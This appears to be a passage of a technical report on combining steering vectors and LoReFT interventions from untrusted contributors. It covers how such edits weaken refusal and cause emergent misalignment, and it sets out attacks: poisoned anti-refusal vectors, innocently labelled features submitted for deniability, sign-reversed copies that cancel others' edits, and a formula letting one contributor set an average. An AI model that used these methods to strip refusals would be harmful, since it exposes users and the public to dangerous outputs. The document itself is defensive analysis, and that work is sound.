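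The labels were a poor guide to whether a vector would make the models easier or harder to misuse. Vectors for self-awareness and sycophancy generally made misuse easier. Vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made it harder, but the second also made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests. An operator who rejected contributions with alarming labels would have accepted some vectors that weakened refusal and rejected some that strengthened it, though there are other obvious reasons to reject a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights.

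Building a steering vector from better examples can prevent some of this damage. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with agreement and 50 harmful ones paired with refusal. The attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 4% without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. Needless refusals fell from 2% to 1% with the new vector and to 0% with the original. The team calls the result preliminary, and it covers one model, but the precaution takes a contributor very little effort.

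### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

Careless contributions can damage more than a model's refusal of harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a failure they called emergent misalignment. Steering can cause a similar failure.

In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained four vectors, each on a single example, only to make Qwen2.5-Coder-14B continue a web-server program with malicious code. Dunefsky then asked the steered model eight open-ended questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used the string "surveil" in 27 of 100 answers with one of the vectors, and in none without steering.

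The malicious-code vectors often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a separate anti-refusal vector alongside each. The anti-refusal vector alone produced far less misbehaviour, and "surveil" never appeared. The malicious-code vectors therefore contributed to the misbehaviour beyond the effect of removing refusals.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, worked at a larger scale. They trained a copy of a model on insecure code and ran both the copy and the original on the same 6,000 coding requests. The steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the average difference between their activations,

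$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t\in T_i}\left(h^{\text{trained}}_{\ell,t}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,t}(x_i)\right),$$

where $T_i$ is the set of token positions in prompt $x_i$. Averaging within each prompt first stops long prompts from dominating. The team added the vectors to the original model at strength 3, while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public test set, that got a coherent harmful answer.

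| Model | Original | Trained on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all six models, the steered original did worse than the copy trained on the bad code. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips also raised the rate on Qwen3.5-27B. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the examples mattered.

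However, the two experiments measure different problems, and a model can have either one without the other. Dunefsky asked innocent questions and got sinister answers. Cao and colleagues sent harmful requests and counted how many the model answered, which is closer to measuring a loss of refusal across many topics.

An honest contributor might make such a vector. For example, a security teacher might want a model that writes flawed programs for students to repair. Dunefsky didn't see the effect with less obviously malicious code, and suspected that the model was too weak to recognise the code as bad. The insecure-code vectors in the table suggest that a contributor can't count on the effect being absent.

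### Three explanations

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap with the refusal direction. For each vector they computed how fast the attack success rate (ASR) changed with strength,

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3},$$

and compared this with the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation in slope, and vectors that pointed away from refusal did the most harm. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it accounted for 2%. These figures come from the jailbreak template that showed the relationship most clearly.

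Overlap appears to explain only part of the change in attack success, despite the strong correlation. When the team subtracted the refusal component from their vectors, the average change shrank by only about 15 to 25% in those five models. They suggest that refusal may involve other directions that the subtraction leaves in place, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. Li and Kasneci's follow-up also found a limited effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the standard refusal direction lowered average attack success only from 12.5% to 10.8%, far less than subtracting their specially trained direction did. The harmful part of those vectors was compact, but most of it lay outside the standard refusal direction.

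Overlap with the refusal direction is an even weaker explanation for random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Even if refusal involved ten directions, a random vector's projection onto the space they span would typically be only about 5% of the vector's length. Korznikov and colleagues also found an average cosine of 0.027 between their 30 most harmful features and the refusal direction.

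The second explanation is that steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers normally handle. Suppose a vector is 0.75 times as long as the activation and at right angles to it. Adding it makes the activation 1.25 times as long and turns it by about 37 degrees. Later layers learned to work with activations the model itself produced, so they may process the result badly. Korznikov and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which steering disrupts the computations that lead to a refusal. This would explain why random directions do harm, and why each one stops the model refusing a different set of requests.

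Reversing a vector helps separate these two explanations. If a vector does harm by pointing away from refusal, its reverse should point towards refusal and make the model safer. Li and Kasneci found roughly this pattern in two Qwen models. Against an automated jailbreak called AutoDAN, their vectors raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-14B by 47.7 points at strength 1.5 and lowered it by 0.7 points when reversed, at strength −1.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the rate rose by 29.9 points at 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. A general disturbance explains harm in both directions more easily than overlap with a single direction does. The reversed vectors did not make Llama less safe on plainly worded requests, so an operator who tested only those requests would have missed the problem.

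The disturbance account doesn't easily explain why the JSON vector weakened refusal. At each token, Xiong and colleagues added just enough of the vector to raise the activation's component along it to the average for prompts that actually ask for JSON. This kept the activation at a normal level along that direction, so the weakening didn't come from excessive steering strength. The combination of a harmful request and a strong JSON signal may still have been unusual.

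Xiong and colleagues explain the loss of refusal by how an answer begins. Once a model has written "I can't", it tends to go on refusing. They compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each token and found the largest differences in the first few. A model that has to open with a curly bracket is less likely to open with an apology. This explanation describes how refusal is lost, and it is compatible with either of the other causes. The team also plotted activations in two dimensions, where 58% of the harmful prompts under JSON steering fell on the harmless side of a dividing line. They treat the plot as an illustration, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances.

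Excessive strength is the third explanation, and the easiest for an operator to act on. Cao and colleagues varied the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B. Harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and to zero at 5, where only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A test at very high strength can therefore make a dangerous vector look harmless, unless the operator also checks whether the answers make sense.

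Strength can't be the whole cause either, because at the same strength, some of Li and colleagues' vectors raised attack success and others lowered it. Strength multiplies the effect a direction already has. The most reasonable reading is that trait vectors weaken safety partly through their overlap with refusal, while random directions do so mostly by disturbing the model's activations. The JSON vector's effect probably comes partly from changing how the answer starts. None of these experiments appears to have measured, for the same set of vectors, both the overlap with refusal and how far the activations moved from their usual range. Doing so would better distinguish the first two explanations.

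### Why the measured damage varies so much

On plainly worded requests, the average harm ranges from about 4% for random directions to 38.5% for the compliance vector on Llama-3-8B. Much of this gap arises because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random directions, while Xiong and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce refusals. The strengths aren't comparable either. In one experiment, a strength of 0.75 means three quarters of an activation's length, while in another, a strength of 1.3 multiplies vectors at nine layers.

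The choice of judge can matter just as much. Xiong and colleagues used two automated judges to measure how often Llama-3-8B refused requests from SorryBench, another set of harmful prompts. The compliance vector lowered the refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one judge and from 86% to 30% according to the other, drops of 14 and 56 points. An operator who compares a contributor's safety score with a published one needs to know that the same judge produced both.

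The results also differ in breadth. The features from *The Rogue Scalpel* affected scattered requests, while Cao and colleagues' insecure-code vector produced harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested on Qwen3.5-27B. Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to how each team built its vectors. That is plausible, because training a model on thousands of bad answers could easily pick out a more general direction than a feature for modal verbs does.

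Larger models don't appear to be safer. Li and colleagues found that attack success depended more steeply on the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-32B than in the 7-billion-parameter version. Steering in random directions made the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 give harmful answers to roughly a quarter of requests, although Korznikov and colleagues had tuned the steering strength to do damage. These are all open models, and the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

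### What an operator can conclude about a contributor

An operator who finds that a contribution weakens refusal can't tell from the size of the effect whether someone intended it. The compliance vector was made from harmless instructions and meant to solve an ordinary problem, but it raised attack success by 36.5 percentage points on one model. That increase is well within the range Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured for deliberately poisoned vectors.

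Subtracting the refusal direction might help distinguish deliberate poisoning from careless contributions. It undid most of the harm from the poisoned vectors, because the attackers had targeted that direction, but much less of the harm from vectors built in good faith. Nobody appears to have tested this difference as a way to detect intent. Such a test could miss an attacker who knew about it and targeted some other harmful direction, and it could wrongly flag a vector built in good faith to reduce refusals.

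An attacker may not need to tamper with a vector, because some unmodified features already weaken refusal. A malicious contributor could submit one of these under its accurate label, such as "brand identity", and cite its public source. If the operator later found the harm, the contributor could plausibly claim not to have known about it.

Strict rules would catch many such submissions, but they would also reject many honest ones. If an operator rejected every vector that made the model comply with even one of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, 82% of the features in *The Rogue Scalpel* would fail. Allowing up to four would still exclude 35% of them, and an attacker who cared about only a few kinds of request could stay under the limit.

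## What goes wrong when separate contributions are combined

An operator can check 25 steering vectors one at a time, find that each barely affects refusal, and still get a model that answers harmful requests once all 25 are running. This happens partly because any small faults the vectors share add up. The vectors can also interfere with one another inside the model. Averaging subspace interventions carelessly can also produce an edit that nobody submitted.

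### Small tilts that add up

Suppose n contributors each supply a steering vector of length one. Every vector has the same small component $c$ along one direction $u$, and the rest of it points somewhere of its own. In the case that matters most here, $u$ is the anti-refusal direction. Contributor i's vector is then

$$v_i = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;e_i,$$

where $e_i$ has length one and is at right angles to $u$ and to every other contributor's $e_j$. The sum of all n vectors is

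$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i = nc\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

The shared parts all point the same way, so together they have length $nc$. The private parts are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem their combined length grows only with the square root of n. The cosine between the sum and $u$ is the shared part divided by the total length:

$$\cos = \frac{nc}{\sqrt{n^2c^2 + n(1-c^2)}}.$$

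With $c = 0.1$ and $n = 25$, the cosine is 2.5/√31, or about 0.45. Each vector alone is about 84 degrees from $u$, but their sum is about 63 degrees from it. With 99 vectors the cosine reaches 0.71, and the shared part is as large as the rest of the sum.

This is an illustration with convenient assumptions, not an experiment, but the numbers are realistic. A cosine of 0.1 is within the range that Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured for clean vectors, and 0.45 is within their range for poisoned ones. Twenty-five vectors that each look clean could therefore add up to one with a cosine as high as a poisoned vector's.

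The table shows what happens to the same 25 vectors under different ways of combining them.

| | Component along the shared direction | Component along each contributor's own direction | Total length | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector alone | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 2.50 | 0.99 | 5.57 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Average, rescaled to length one | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

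Averaging divides everything by 25, so the cosine doesn't change. The shared component returns to 0.1, the amount each contributor supplied, but each advertised behaviour drops to 1/25 of its strength. Because averaging keeps what the contributions have in common and dilutes the rest, it helps when the contributors all want the same behaviour but does harm when all they share is a component that reduces refusal.

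If an operator averages steering vectors for 25 different behaviours, none of the behaviours will work very well, and the operator will probably turn up the strength. Rescaling the average to length one makes the component the vectors share four and a half times as large as in any one vector. Restoring each behaviour to full strength requires multiplying the average by 25, which gives the sum of the vectors.

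The build-up depends on the tilts pointing the same way. If 25 honest contributors have tilts of 0.1 with random signs, most of the tilts cancel. The total along $u$ is typically around 0.5 instead of 2.5, and the sum's cosine with $u$ stays near 0.1. A consistent tilt needs a common cause, such as one attacker behind many contributions or a template for writing examples that many careless contributors copied. A minority also has to tilt further for the same effect. If only five of the 25 vectors lean towards $u$, each needs a cosine of about 0.49 to bring the sum's cosine to 0.45, and a tilt that large is much easier to notice.

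Nobody appears to have tested directly whether individually harmless steering vectors can add up to a harmful one. In the closest result, Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 narrowly harmful vectors, and the average weakened refusal across many kinds of request. But each of those vectors already did some harm alone, so the result doesn't show that harmless ones would have the same effect when combined.

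### Vectors that interfere with one another

Researchers have more often measured a different problem, in which vectors lose their intended effects when applied together. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters towards one, two or three traits at once. The traits were either tones, such as concise or cautious, or dispositions, such as empathy or deception. The team summed the vectors, used the largest strength that kept the answers coherent, and had a language model score each trait. With one vector, the targeted trait improved in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of traits. With three, only 28 to 58% of the targeted traits improved, and most of that drop occurred when the second vector was added.

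Overlap between the vectors explains some of this. If the operator adds vectors of length one at strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, the total push along vector i is

$$\alpha_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_j \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" in one of the smaller models. When both are added at equal strength, each cancels 45% of the other's push. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding them at equal strength gives each 46% more push than the operator intended. Correcting this by changing one vector's strength also changes the push along all the others.

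A vector's length also affects its influence on the sum. At one layer, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two such vectors are at right angles, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the long one and 0.34 with the short one, so it points mostly in the long vector's direction. A contributor could gain influence just by submitting a longer vector, unless the operator first rescales every vector to a common length.

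Rescaling vectors and avoiding overlap don't solve the whole problem. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) combined vectors for nine languages with vectors for seven behavioural traits, each steered in both directions, on nine models. The vectors were nearly at right angles to one another and all had length one. Each acted at every layer, at a constant strength tuned for that vector alone. On two Llama models, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three. Guessing would score roughly 30%, so the third vector may have lowered accuracy only slightly because there was little left to lose.

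Two vectors at right angles don't cancel at the layer where the operator adds them, but later layers process them together. A vector that works well on the model's ordinary activations also has to work on activations that other vectors have already changed. The total edit gets longer too. Two vectors of equal length at right angles make an edit 1.41 times as long as either one, and here the edit is repeated at every layer.

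Another result from Ghasemi and colleagues supports the idea that changing the activation's length causes part of the damage. Their method rotates the activation towards the desired traits and keeps its length fixed. On six tests of general ability, accuracy mostly stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model's, even with three traits. However, the method also skips tokens that already show the trait, which may explain part of the result.

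Gurgurov and colleagues got much better results by training gates that set each vector's strength based on the current activation. They gave each language-behaviour pair a score out of 100, using an average that falls sharply if any one part of the task fails.

| How the operator sets the strengths | Average score over 126 pairings |
|---|---|
| Constant strength for each vector | 49.6 |
| A gate for each vector, trained alone | 64.8 |
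| Gates trained together for each pairing | 82.5 |
| No steering, just instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, gates pushed with the same sign at 71% of the layers and tokens when trained separately, but at only 39% when trained together. The best strength for a vector thus depends on which other vectors are running, so no contributor can recommend a strength that suits every combination. Joint training fixes this for a known combination, but the operator has to repeat it for each new one.

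Plain addition can work under better conditions. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) added each vector at a single layer where it worked well alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, they added a language vector at layer 6 and a jailbreak vector, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, at layer 14. On all four models tested (8 to 70 billion parameters), combining these two types of vector worked better on average than asking for both effects in the prompt. Language and conciseness vectors, which overlap somewhat at later layers, combined less reliably and usually did worse than a prompt. Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors must be nearly at right angles to each other to combine well.

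Beating a prompt is weak evidence for the jailbreak pair, because models often refuse when told to drop their restrictions. Still, the finding fits an earlier result in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), where merging several vectors into one mostly failed and adding them at different places in the model worked better. The disagreement with Gurgurov and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks, since they steered at every layer. Nearly right angles between vectors seem to help, but they aren't enough when the edits are frequent and strong.

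Vectors that combine well can still be a safety risk. The pair that Kang and colleagues combined most successfully was a useful language vector and one that removes refusals. A harmful contribution that doesn't interfere with the others is harder for an operator to notice than one that makes the answers incoherent.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger failure, but that failure is weak evidence of interference. With summed vectors, Qwen3-8B met two checkable constraints at once, such as a language and a word count, in at most 1.6% of its answers. Even a single steering vector is poor at enforcing constraints like exact word counts, so most of the failure may not come from combining vectors. The same experiment is more informative about adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights.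 On combinations of the 11 behaviours that the team used most in training, the model met two constraints 81.5% of the time with merged adapters, and three constraints 58.4% of the time. With plain instructions, the rates were 90.7% and 83.7%, so adding a third constraint lowered the success rate much more for adapters.

These teams mostly asked whether the intended effects survive. None appears to have measured whether combining vectors that each preserve refusal still preserves it.

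### Too many combinations to test

The obvious response is to test the combinations themselves. That is easy if the operator applies one fixed set of contributions to everyone, because there is only one combined model to test. If users can pick from a catalogue, the number of combinations quickly gets out of hand. A catalogue of 10,000 contributions contains

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

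pairs. At one pair per second, testing them all would take about 19 months. With 100 harmful requests for each pair, the operator would have to generate and judge almost five billion answers. There are also about 167 billion sets of three, and each set can behave differently at different strengths.

Small catalogues have the same problem if users can load as many vectors as they like. Twenty-five vectors form only 300 pairs but more than 33 million combinations of any size. By comparison, Gurgurov and colleagues tested 126 pairs and 108 sets of three. Adding one vector to a catalogue of 10,000 creates 10,000 new pairs, so testing never finishes while contributions keep arriving.

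Testing each contribution alone can't replace this work, since *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters that are safe separately can be unsafe together. An operator can quickly compute the cosine of every pair of steering vectors, but the knowledge-test results above show that vectors with cosines near zero can still do serious damage together. It is more practical to restrict which combinations users can run, for example by allowing only a few vectors at a time from a short approved list, though this gives up some of the benefit of having many contributors.

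### How FedReFT combines learned interventions

Each steering vector is one list of numbers, so averaging several of them is at least a clear operation. A LoReFT intervention has three parts, $R$, $W$ and $b$, that have to work together. FedReFT combines such interventions from simulated clients over several rounds.

In each round, a client trains its own $R$, $W$ and $b$ on its own examples and sends all three to the server. Siddika and colleagues found that the score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell from 94.3 to 64.0 when clients left out $b$, and to 74.1 when they left out $W$.

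The server then prepares a separate package for each client from the other clients' contributions, a scheme called All-But-Me. For client k, it takes the geometric median of the other clients' $W$ matrices, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers shift this point less than they shift a mean. The server computes the medians of the $R$ matrices and the $b$ lists the same way, with each of the three calculations independent of the others.

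Next, the client mixes the package with its own intervention. For each of the three parts, written here as $X$, it computes

$$X_k^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,X_k^{\text{local}} + \alpha\,X_k^{\text{others}}.$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is a mixing weight, not a steering strength. The client tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one with the lowest error on its own validation examples. The rows of $R$ must have length one and be at right angles to each other. After mixing, they usually no longer meet this requirement, so the client re-orthogonalises $R$ by adjusting the rows until they do, then begins another round of training.

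FedReFT scored slightly higher than federated averaging: 70.8 against 70.2 on commonsense questions, 17.2 against 15.4 on arithmetic, and 89.8 against 88.2 on language understanding. It also needs very little communication. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, it scored 49.7% with 4.2 million trained parameters, while the best competing adapter method scored 46.6% with 30.4 million.

FedReFT's results are more mixed than its abstract suggests, which describes the method as consistently better than the leading alternatives. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapter method FLoRA scored higher on four of five commonsense tests. FedReFT won the fifth by 91.5% to 81.8%, which lifts its average over the five tests to 76.4%, just above FLoRA's 76.1%, although the averages printed in the paper put FLoRA ahead. FLoRA trained 22 times as many parameters, so efficiency is a stronger argument for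 FedReFT than accuracy.

These experiments provide little evidence about a shared model with untrusted contributors. Each client gets its own version of the intervention, and a client that receives a bad package can ignore it by setting its mixing weight to zero. An operator who applies one combined intervention to every user doesn't have that option. The experiments also used only a handful of clients, all honest, and Siddika and colleagues leave adversarial clients to future work.

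### The same intervention in different numbers

Taking separate medians or averages of $R$, $W$ and $b$ assumes that the same numbers mean the same thing in every contribution. They don't. Take any orthogonal matrix $Q$ of size r by r, which is a matrix that rotates or reflects without changing lengths, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Replace $R$, $W$ and $b$ with $QR$, $QW$ and $Qb$. The edit becomes

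$$(QR)^\top(QWh + Qb - QRh) = R^\top Q^\top Q\,(Wh + b - Rh) = R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

This is the original edit. The two files contain different numbers but have exactly the same effect on every activation, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

The simplest case is one direction with $Q = -1$, which reverses every sign. In the toy model, the intervention with R = (0, 1), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 1 added (0, −3) to the activation (2, 5). With the signs reversed, R = (0, −1), W = (−0.5, 0) and b = −1. The current position along R is now −5 and the target is −2, a difference of 3, so the intervention still adds 3 × (0, −1) = (0, −3). But the average of the two files is R = (0, 0), W = (0, 0) and b = 0, which does nothing, even though both contributors submitted the same intervention. Re-orthogonalising the average doesn't help, because a row of zeros has no direction.

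With more directions, the damage can be partial and harder to spot. Suppose two contributors both use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) but list them in opposite orders. After averaging, both rows of R are (0.5, 0.5), so the combined intervention controls only one direction instead of two.

How often contributions differ in sign or order depends on how the contributors train. Federated clients that start from the same values and train briefly tend to stay close to one another. When contributors start from random values and train independently, nothing makes their signs or order match. With a single direction, about half of all pairs of contributors would have opposite signs. A geometric median helps if most contributors happen to agree on a sign, because it stays close to the majority. With many directions, there may be no combination of signs and order that most contributors share.

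An attacker can also exploit this ambiguity to disable another person's intervention by submitting a copy with its signs reversed. The copy passes every test the original passes, but it cancels the original in the average.

### Edits that nobody submitted

Averaging the parts separately can also create new behaviour. For two contributors, the product of the averaged $R$ and $W$ is

$$\bar R^\top \bar W = \tfrac14\left(R_1^\top W_1 + R_1^\top W_2 + R_2^\top W_1 + R_2^\top W_2\right).$$

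The two middle terms combine one person's directions with the other's targets. Neither contributor submitted them, and the operator hasn't tested them.

These terms can weaken refusal even if both contributions are harmless. The toy model refuses when the second number in its activation is above 4. One contributor supplies an intervention that removes bullet points by setting the first number to zero, with R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0) and b = 0. Another supplies one that makes the model slightly more cautious by adding 1 to the second number, with R = (0, 1), W = (0, 1) and b = 1. A user asks for weapon instructions in bullet points, which gives the activation (8, 5).

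| Intervention | Resulting activation | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 5) | Refuses |
| Bullet-point remover | (0, 5) | Refuses |
| Extra caution | (8, 6) | Refuses |
| Average of R, W and b | (6.25, 3.25) | Answers |
| Average of R, W and b, with R rescaled to length one | (3.62, 0.62) | Answers |
| Average of the two edits | (4, 5.5) | Refuses |

The averaged R is (0.5, 0.5), which mixes the bullet-point direction with the refusal direction. An edit meant to lower the bullet-point number now lowers the refusal number too. Re-orthogonalising R makes the problem worse here because it lengthens R without changing W and b to match.

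Adapters have the same weakness. A LoRA adapter changes the model's weights by adding $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) explains that averaging the $B$ and $A$ matrices separately introduces cross-client terms $B_iA_j$. Rotating each client's matrices into better alignment reduces the resulting error without changing any client's own product, but it generally doesn't remove the error entirely. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error also compounds from round to round in federated training.

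Attackers can exploit the difference between an adapter's parts and their product even when there is no averaging error. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning, which exploits servers that check an adapter's two matrices separately but never check their product. An operator who accepts LoReFT files should therefore examine the edit that a file's three parts produce together, as well as the parts themselves.

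### Averaging the products instead

The last row of the table suggests a better method. Multiplying out the LoReFT formula gives

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top W h + R^\top b - R^\top R h.$$

The edit depends on the three parts only through the products $R^\top W$, $R^\top b$ and $R^\top R$. Replacing $R$, $W$ and $b$ with $QR$, $QW$ and $Qb$ leaves all three products unchanged, because each contains $Q^\top Q$. Two files for the same intervention therefore have the same products, and their average is the intervention itself. There are no cross-client terms either. Averaging the products of K contributions gives exactly the average of the K edits:

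$$\bar\Phi(h) = h + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^\top(W_k h + b_k - R_k h).$$

Averaging LoReFT interventions can raise the rank of the edit, which is the number of independent directions in which it can move an activation. One intervention has rank at most r, but the average of K of them can have rank up to Kr. With r = 4, a hundred contributors can produce an edit along 400 directions, and 1,024 contributors can cover all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The combined edit then loses one of LoReFT's attractions, which is that it leaves most of the activation unchanged.

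The average is also not strictly a LoReFT intervention. In the toy example, the bullet-point remover alone moves the first number from 8 to its target of 0, but the average of the two edits moves it only to 4.

Storage is manageable. For each place where the interventions act, an operator can store the original parts of all 100 contributions, about 3.3 million numbers, and average the edits as the model runs. Combining them into one full matrix would require storing about 16.8 million numbers. Both amounts are small compared with a model with 8 billion parameters, although the total grows if the interventions act at many layers and token positions.

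Another option is to cut the average back to r directions, keeping the ones with the largest effect. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) reports how much this loses for adapters that clients trained on X-rays from four cohorts. The server averaged the products and cut the result back to the original rank, which on average kept 94.6% of the update's "singular-value energy", a measure of its total size across all directions.

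Cutting the combined update to r directions may lose more when the contributions are steering edits. The four X-ray clients were adapting the same model to similar images, so their updates had a lot in common. If four contributors make equally strong edits along completely different directions, keeping r of the 4r directions preserves only a quarter of the energy. The cut also favours large edits over small ones, so it can delete an honest contributor's modest change and keep an attacker's exaggerated one.

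*FedEx-LoRA* (2024) avoids the loss for adapters by adding to the model's frozen weights whatever the small matrices can't represent. An operator could do something similar with steering, but the result would no longer be a small file that is easy to switch off.

Averaging the products avoids the errors of combining the parts separately, but it doesn't protect the operator from a malicious contributor. The rows of $R$ must have length one, which limits $R^\top R$, but LoReFT doesn't limit the size of $W$ or $b$. A contributor who makes either large enough can move the average edit as far as they like.

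## Robust averaging: how the rules work and how they did on steering data

An operator can replace the plain average of contributions with a rule that limits how far a few bad ones can move the result. Federated learning researchers call this robust aggregation, and most of their rules work on any list of numbers, including a steering vector. However, the proofs for these rules assume a lot about the honest contributors. In the main test so far on corrupted steering data, most of the robust methods barely helped.

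To compare the rules, suppose five people each contribute a steering vector, and their components along the refusal direction are 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.05 and 10. The first four are ordinary and average 0.0125. The fifth would make the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A contributor who wanted fewer refusals could send −10 instead, and the rules would treat it the same way.

### One contributor can move a plain mean anywhere

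The mean of the five numbers is 2.01, about 160 times the honest average. The fifth contributor could also have aimed for any other mean. For example, the first four numbers add up to 0.05, so sending −15.05 would make the mean exactly −3.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against any average with fixed weights. If the operator computes $\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_K v_K$ and no weight is zero, contributor K can produce any result $u$ by sending

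$$v_K = \frac{1}{\lambda_K}\left(u - \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\lambda_i v_i\right).$$

Putting this into the average cancels everyone else's contribution and leaves $u$. The formula applies to whole vectors, so one person can set all 4,096 numbers in the average at once. Making the average exactly $u$ requires knowing what the others sent, but a rough guess gets close. In the example, sending −15 gives a mean of −2.99. The operator could stop the attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but would first have to know who the attacker is.

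Pooling example texts restricts what contributors can send, but it doesn't make the average more robust. If a text produces an extreme activation, that activation still counts in full.

### Norm clipping

The simplest fix is to limit each vector's length. The operator picks a limit $C$, replaces each vector with

$$\tilde v_i = v_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\right),$$

and averages the results. Vectors shorter than $C$ stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length $C$ without changing direction.

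Suppose the four ordinary vectors in the example have length 1, the fifth points entirely along the refusal direction, and the length limit is 1. The fifth vector's component along that direction shrinks from 10 to 1, and the mean becomes (0.05 + 1)/5 = 0.21. This is about a tenth of the plain mean, but still 17 times the average of the four ordinary vectors.

With clipping, each bad contributor can add at most $C/K$ to the average, so the protection weakens steadily as bad contributors join, rather than failing all at once. The method assumes only that the operator can choose a sensible limit. A limit that is too low weakens honest vectors, and one that is too high lets more of an attack through. *ByzFL*, an open-source library of robust rules (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), uses clipping mainly as a preparation step before a stronger rule. It also includes a version of clipping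 that adapts the limit to the data.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each number in the vector separately:

$$g_k = \mathrm{median}(v_{1k}, v_{2k}, \dots, v_{Kk}).$$

The median of the five numbers is 0.05. Whatever the fifth contributor sends, the four honest values keep the median between 0 and 0.05. This protection lasts as long as fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. If three of the five were malicious, they could put the median anywhere.

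The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes a share $\beta$ of the values from each end and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)K}\sum_{i \in U_k} v_{ik},$$

where $U_k$ is the set of contributors whose values survive at coordinate k. With $\beta = 0.2$, the operator drops −0.1 and 10, and the other three numbers average 0.05. The trimmed share has to be at least as large as the share of bad contributors. If a second person also sent 10, in place of the 0.05, trimming one value from each end would leave 0, 0.1 and 10, with a mean of 3.37. The median would be 0.1. The median therefore has the advantage that the operator doesn't need to estimate how many contributors are bad.

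Neither rule recovers the honest average if the honest values are far apart. In a demonstration that comes with *ByzFL*, three honest contributors send 1, 4 and 7 for the first coordinate and an attacker sends −4. The honest mean is 4 and the plain mean of all four values is 2. The trimmed mean is 2.5, which removes only a quarter of the error the attacker caused.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these two rules can be. Suppose K contributors each have n examples and a share $\alpha$ of the contributors is bad. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of dimension, the error is about

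$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

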